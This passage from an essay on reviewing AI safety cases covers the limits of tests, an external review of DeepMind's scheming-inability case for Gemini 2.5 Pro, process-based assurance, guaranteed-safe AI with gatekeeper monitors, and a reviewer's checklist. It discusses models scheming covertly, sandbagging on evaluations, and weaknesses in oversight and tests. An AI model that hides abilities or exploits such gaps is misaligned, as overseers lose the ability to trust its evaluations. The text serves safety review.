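A scope statement for tests needs the same seven fields as one for a proof. The list of tasks replaces the verified set. The settings also include the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and its scaffolding (the software that lets it act). The counts should include any tests the developer ran but left out of the case.

However, a test suite gives no "for all", even inside its own range. Suppose a model refuses 200 different requests for help with a dangerous task, each tried once. This leaves several gaps that a proof over a set of requests would not have:

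- Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request might succeed on another try. If every request succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of 200 refusals in a row would still be 13%.
- The suite doesn't cover rewordings of the 200 requests.
- The developer chose the requests, so they are not a random sample of use. The rule of three therefore gives no limit on the failure rate in service.

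The exception is a set of inputs small enough for the developer to test in full, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input. But nobody can list every conversation a frontier model will have.

When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the result shows only that it did not succeed with those prompts and tools. Better prompts might bring out the ability, or the model might have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Such tests therefore can't establish that a model lacks an ability, because they give only a lower limit on what it can do.

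### DeepMind's scheming inability case

Google DeepMind faced this problem when it published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. The case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and four colleagues described their external review of the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, using Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to invent.

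#### The argument and its merits

At the top of DeepMind's diagram is the claim that a model X in a deployment Y "could not cause severe harm", even if it is misaligned. Two premises support it:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to act as covertly as the most skilled humans, which DeepMind calls stealth.
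2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder, and the argument holds even if the model lacks only one of the two abilities. Suppose we are 80% sure the model lacks stealth and 70% sure it lacks situational awareness. If those judgments are independent, we can be 94% sure that it lacks at least one. If one flaw could undermine both sets of tests, the figure could be as low as 80%.

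DeepMind supports the first premise by citing the research literature and comparing the model to employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second premise, DeepMind ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers call the evaluations thoughtful, commend DeepMind for releasing them, and say it is unusually open about the case's possible defeaters.

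#### What the evidence covers

The review contains enough detail to draft a scope statement for the case.

| Field | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Artifact and version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested mainly without the surrounding system; unclear whether the claim includes tools, memory and scaffolding |
| Tested set | Five stealth evaluations and eleven of situational awareness |
| Property and threshold | Worse than humans on the stealth tasks; below a somewhat arbitrary pass rate on the awareness tasks |
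| Assumptions | The tasks reflect the abilities that matter in use; the model did not hold back; oversight of AI is at least as strong as oversight of employees |
| Tool and settings | Mostly single sessions for situational awareness; no measures against sandbagging |
| Counts | Detailed evaluation results, but few and noisy human baselines |
| Not covered | Unclear for misuse by people and for honest mistakes |

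DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it described severe harm as significant harm to humanity and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own threshold, which was more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could also mean either deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

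The reviewers also count the eleven evaluations as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them follow one pattern, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. They think only two of the five stealth evaluations give meaningful support.

They conclude that the tests moderately support the narrow claims, which are that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks. The tests only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in deployment. A claim that fits the evidence would be something like this:

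> On the tasks DeepMind designed, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth or the situationally aware behaviour the tasks measure. The tests did not rule out that the model was sandbagging or that it could do better with different scaffolding.

The step from there to "could not cause severe harm" needs everything in the assumptions row, as well as the first premise.

#### Is the first premise true?

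The diagram includes the claim that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers give counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody needed stealth in either case. (Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's is above it.)

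The CrowdStrike failure refutes the claim about people as DeepMind wrote it. It is weaker evidence against the narrower argument in the paper's text, which is about deliberate scheming. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the top claim to match the text or adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm.

They also recommend showing that both abilities are missing, rather than that at least one is. This would make the case more resilient if one ability turned out to be unnecessary for causing harm. The argument still wouldn't be deductive, because the reviewers also describe accidents that require neither ability.

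#### Defeaters left open

The reviewers list twenty defeaters and mark ten as already named by DeepMind. Five of these ten concern the comparison with employees. For example, an AI system may work faster than people can check its work, and a company may oversee it less closely to save money. The other five concern the tests, which may be too narrow, use noisy human baselines or fail to bring out the model's full ability.

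DeepMind calls the defeaters to its safety case important but expects the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers take this to mean that DeepMind accepts the residual risks. They object that DeepMind neither estimates those risks nor explains why they are acceptable. They also argue that nobody can accept a residual risk while the defeaters behind it are unmitigated.

The objection is sound. Naming a defeater helps a reviewer but doesn't reduce the risk. The reviewers go too far, though, in adding that a completed case should have no defeaters, since Assurance 2.0 allows justified residual doubts. DeepMind could therefore have answered by refuting some of the ten defeaters and giving a reason for accepting each of the others.

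DeepMind also did not say how confident it was in the top claim, or how much confidence the decision required. The reviewers did not calculate a confidence figure themselves because the defeaters were unresolved. They ask developers to at least name the parts of their case that they consider weakest.

Some of the criticism depends on what the case was for. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had supported a decision to deploy the model, and they judged it as if it had. They note that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would require about three billion independent tests without a failure. Sixteen evaluations provide far too little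 evidence for that, so a deployment case held to that standard would need other kinds of evidence. If DeepMind meant the case as a research sketch, the objections are better read as a list of what to add. The reviewers also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

#### What the reviewers recommend

The reviewers think the developer should state the decision the case supports, define the harm, describe the system and its surroundings, and specify the conditions under which the case expires. DeepMind said its case would cover immediate successors within four months but did not tie this to anything measurable. An expiry condition is especially important here because developers are working to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but also weaken the case.

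They advise review teams to make their own list of risks before reading the developer's, so that the developer's list doesn't limit their thinking. Members should work alone first and then compare notes. The team found many of the main problems on its first reading. If it had been in close contact with DeepMind, it could have sent the case back then and asked for the missing information.

### How should developers build such cases?

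The reviewers also objected that DeepMind relied on tests of the finished product, with no evidence about how the company builds, changes and oversees its models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of most safety-case research in the AI alignment community. They say this research treats a system as safe to deploy because tests at the end found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

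Feakins and colleagues would start with a list of hazards. The developer eliminates each hazard if possible, reduces its probability or severity if not, and documents the risk that remains. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept that risk. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported cutting the rate of scheming in their tests from over 10% to under 1%. Under this approach, the remaining scheming would be residual risk that the developer has to accept or reduce further.

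Their own example also shows how easily a gap can appear. Its top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the argument beneath it covers only two hazards, which they chose as illustrations: deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A real case with the same structure would need a side-claim that no other hazard could be catastrophic.

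Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that writing safety cases has bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is the ideal, but a company that writes its case just before a release will not get this benefit. Evidence about process also can't replace evidence about the model, because a careful team can still train a dangerous model.

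Researchers at the University of York, where Feakins and Habli work, have also proposed a general template. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as balanced, integrated and grounded. It covers the whole system and applies to both narrow and frontier AI. Habli and colleagues want every case to take account of context, be traceable and match its effort to the risk. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) presents the template as combining the technical and social sides of safety in one argument. A whole-system argument helps someone with a partial proof because it has a place for everything the proof leaves out, but a large diagram can make a small proof look more important than it is.

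#### Assessing whether the decision-maker understands the case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues, addresses a newer problem. A safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now produce a polished case quickly, so a case may no longer show that anyone understands the system.

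They propose that the decision-maker sign a Personal Understanding Statement covering the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker should be able to explain, reason about, and challenge each of these, predict what would follow if something changed, and say how each would have to be revised.

The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. This is a sensible way to handle proofs. An executive who relies on a certificate can defer to an expert on how bound propagation works, as long as the statement includes the reasons for trusting that expert. But the executive needs to know which inputs the certificate covers, because the decision depends on that.

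The paper also includes questions for reviewing cases that look suspiciously tidy, such as whether the argument holds only because someone narrowed the system boundary. Narrowing a claim to fit a proof is good practice, but it is misleading unless the top claim is narrowed too.

The researchers applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They found that the method improved the safety case as well as documenting it. They have devised tests for decision-makers but have not tried them yet, so nobody knows whether a signed statement would distinguish people who understand a case from people who have prepared good answers.

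### How far can proofs carry AI safety?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose replacing much of this testing and judgment with proofs. A developer would need a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then have to prove that the system meets the specification in the world model. Above some level of risk, the developer would be responsible for providing such a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that research could plausibly make this feasible while keeping such systems competitive.

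*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) described a programme at the British research agency ARIA to build on this idea. The programme planned to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check and limit the actions of other AI systems. ARIA said at the time that it would develop quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

#### The objection about specifications and world models

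Critics reply that the proof is the easy part and that the weak points are the specification and the world model, which they think a verifier can't check against reality. Doubt about the world model adds to the upper bound on risk, as doubt about the certificate did in the coverage example.

If a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a billion, as in aviation, but we are only 99% sure of the world model, the limit on the total risk is about one in a hundred. A better proof can't lower it, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model. A wrong specification causes the same problem. This kind of error got through in libcrux, even though the engineers were specifying well-understood arithmetic rather than the effects of an AI system on people.

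Feakins and colleagues also doubt the proofs. They expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, since people have long questioned how practical these methods are even for simpler software. Smith's *The Guarantee Is a Chimera* (November 2026) compares neural networks to people, who can't be guaranteed never to cross a red line. The comparison is less convincing when the guarantee is about what surrounds the network, because we can check the controls that contain a network without proving that the network itself is trustworthy.

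#### The case for guarantees in 2026

Supporters of guarantees point to the limits of testing. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, says tests are crucial for finding failures but can't establish that important classes of problems are absent. It plans to define safety properties in advance and build systems that provably have them. It also plans to study whether the guarantees still hold when people combine models, tools and institutions. This is a welcome aim because separately proved components have often failed together. So far RESI has described a research plan but no results.

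In late 2025, ARIA's programme moved money from specialised AI models towards tools for modelling and proof. Ammann gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis: AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is much less useful if people can run the same kind of AI without one.

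The programme changed its goal because of timing and politics, without showing whether the original proofs were possible. Its new, more modest goal is to put guarantees on things that AI produces, such as code and control systems.

Ammann largely accepts the critics' main point. As proof tools improve, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people have to check those carefully. The programme's world models can represent uncertainty, including uncertainty with no known probabilities. Under the programme, AI would also help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases, and monitors would check during operation whether observations still fit the world model. All of these would help, but allowing for more uncertainty weakens the proved limit, and a monitor can miss situations that the world model left out.

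The remaining disagreement is mostly about where anyone can write an adequate specification and world model. Engineers have good models of processors and power grids, but nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will react to a chatbot. A reviewer can therefore take a proof technique seriously for a claim about a sandbox but doubt it for a claim that a model "will not manipulate users".

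Theoretical safety arguments are easier to judge when their authors state the limits. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has separate headings for what it establishes, what it does not establish and its key assumptions. Every safety case that relies on a theorem should include all three.

### A reviewer's procedure

It saves time to begin with the questions that are quick to answer and could end the review.

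1. What decision does the case support? A research sketch and a justification for deployment need different standards.
2. What exactly is the top claim? It should name the system and version, the deployment, the harm and the period. If any of these is missing, send the case back before reading the evidence.
3. What kind of evidence supports each claim: a proof, a test or someone's judgment? For proofs and tests, find the scope statement or draft one.
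4. Does the evidence apply to the deployed system, with the same weights, scaffolding, tools and settings?
5. What side-claim connects the scope of the evidence to the claim above it? Write it out in full, even if the developer did not. "The model behaves in use as it did in these tests" is much easier to challenge once it is on the page.
6. If every premise were true, would the conclusion follow?
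7. Which defeaters are open? For each one that the developer has accepted, find out who accepted it and why.
8. Which pieces of evidence could fail for the same reason? Count those as one piece, as the reviewers did with the nine similar evaluations.
9. How confident is the developer, and does the decision require more confidence than that?
10. What change or observation would make the case invalid, and who is watching for it?

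Question 9 comes late because a reviewer who reads the confidence figure first may find it hard to ignore.

#### Wordings that signal an overclaim

Some phrases are warning signs because they leave out the set, the property or the threshold. They may still summarize sound work, so the reviewer should ask for the missing part before objecting.

| Wording | What is missing | What to request |
|---|---|---|
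| "The model is verified" | The property and the set of inputs | The exact theorem and the version it applies to |
| "Robust" | The kind and size of change | The disturbances covered, and the share of inputs with a certificate |
| "Proven safe" | A formal meaning of "safe" | The property proved, and the argument from it to safety |
| "Passed all safety evaluations" | The number of tests and how someone chose them | Every test attempted, with thresholds and the dates when they were set |
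| "Cannot do X" | The effort made to bring out the ability | Prompts, tools, number of attempts and checks for sandbagging |
| "Subject to human oversight" | Who checks what, and how quickly they can act | Roles, response times and evidence that the checks work |

"Cannot" deserves particular suspicion when the evidence consists of tests. "Did not, in 500 attempts with these tools" is usually what the developer knows.

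#### When the scope is missing

If a safety case cites a proof without stating its scope, the reviewer should ask for the file the verifier read, the formal property, the verifier's settings and log, and the counts of proved, refuted and undecided cases. A developer who ran a verifier already has all of these, so the request should take only hours to answer.

For tests, the reviewer should request the full task list, including abandoned tasks, and a sample of complete transcripts. The transcripts can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool was broken. The reviewer should also ask which result would have changed the developer's mind, because if none would have, the tests were not evidence for the claim.

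The reviewers of DeepMind's case suggest that when evidence is too sensitive to publish, the developer should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and give trusted reviewers controlled access to it.

If the developer can't or won't provide the scope, the reviewer should interpret the evidence as narrowly as is reasonable. A certificate that doesn't state the set it covers supports no claim about use, and a test result supports a claim only about the runs the developer can show. The reviewer should then mark the broader claim as unsupported, and the developer can later supply the missing evidence.
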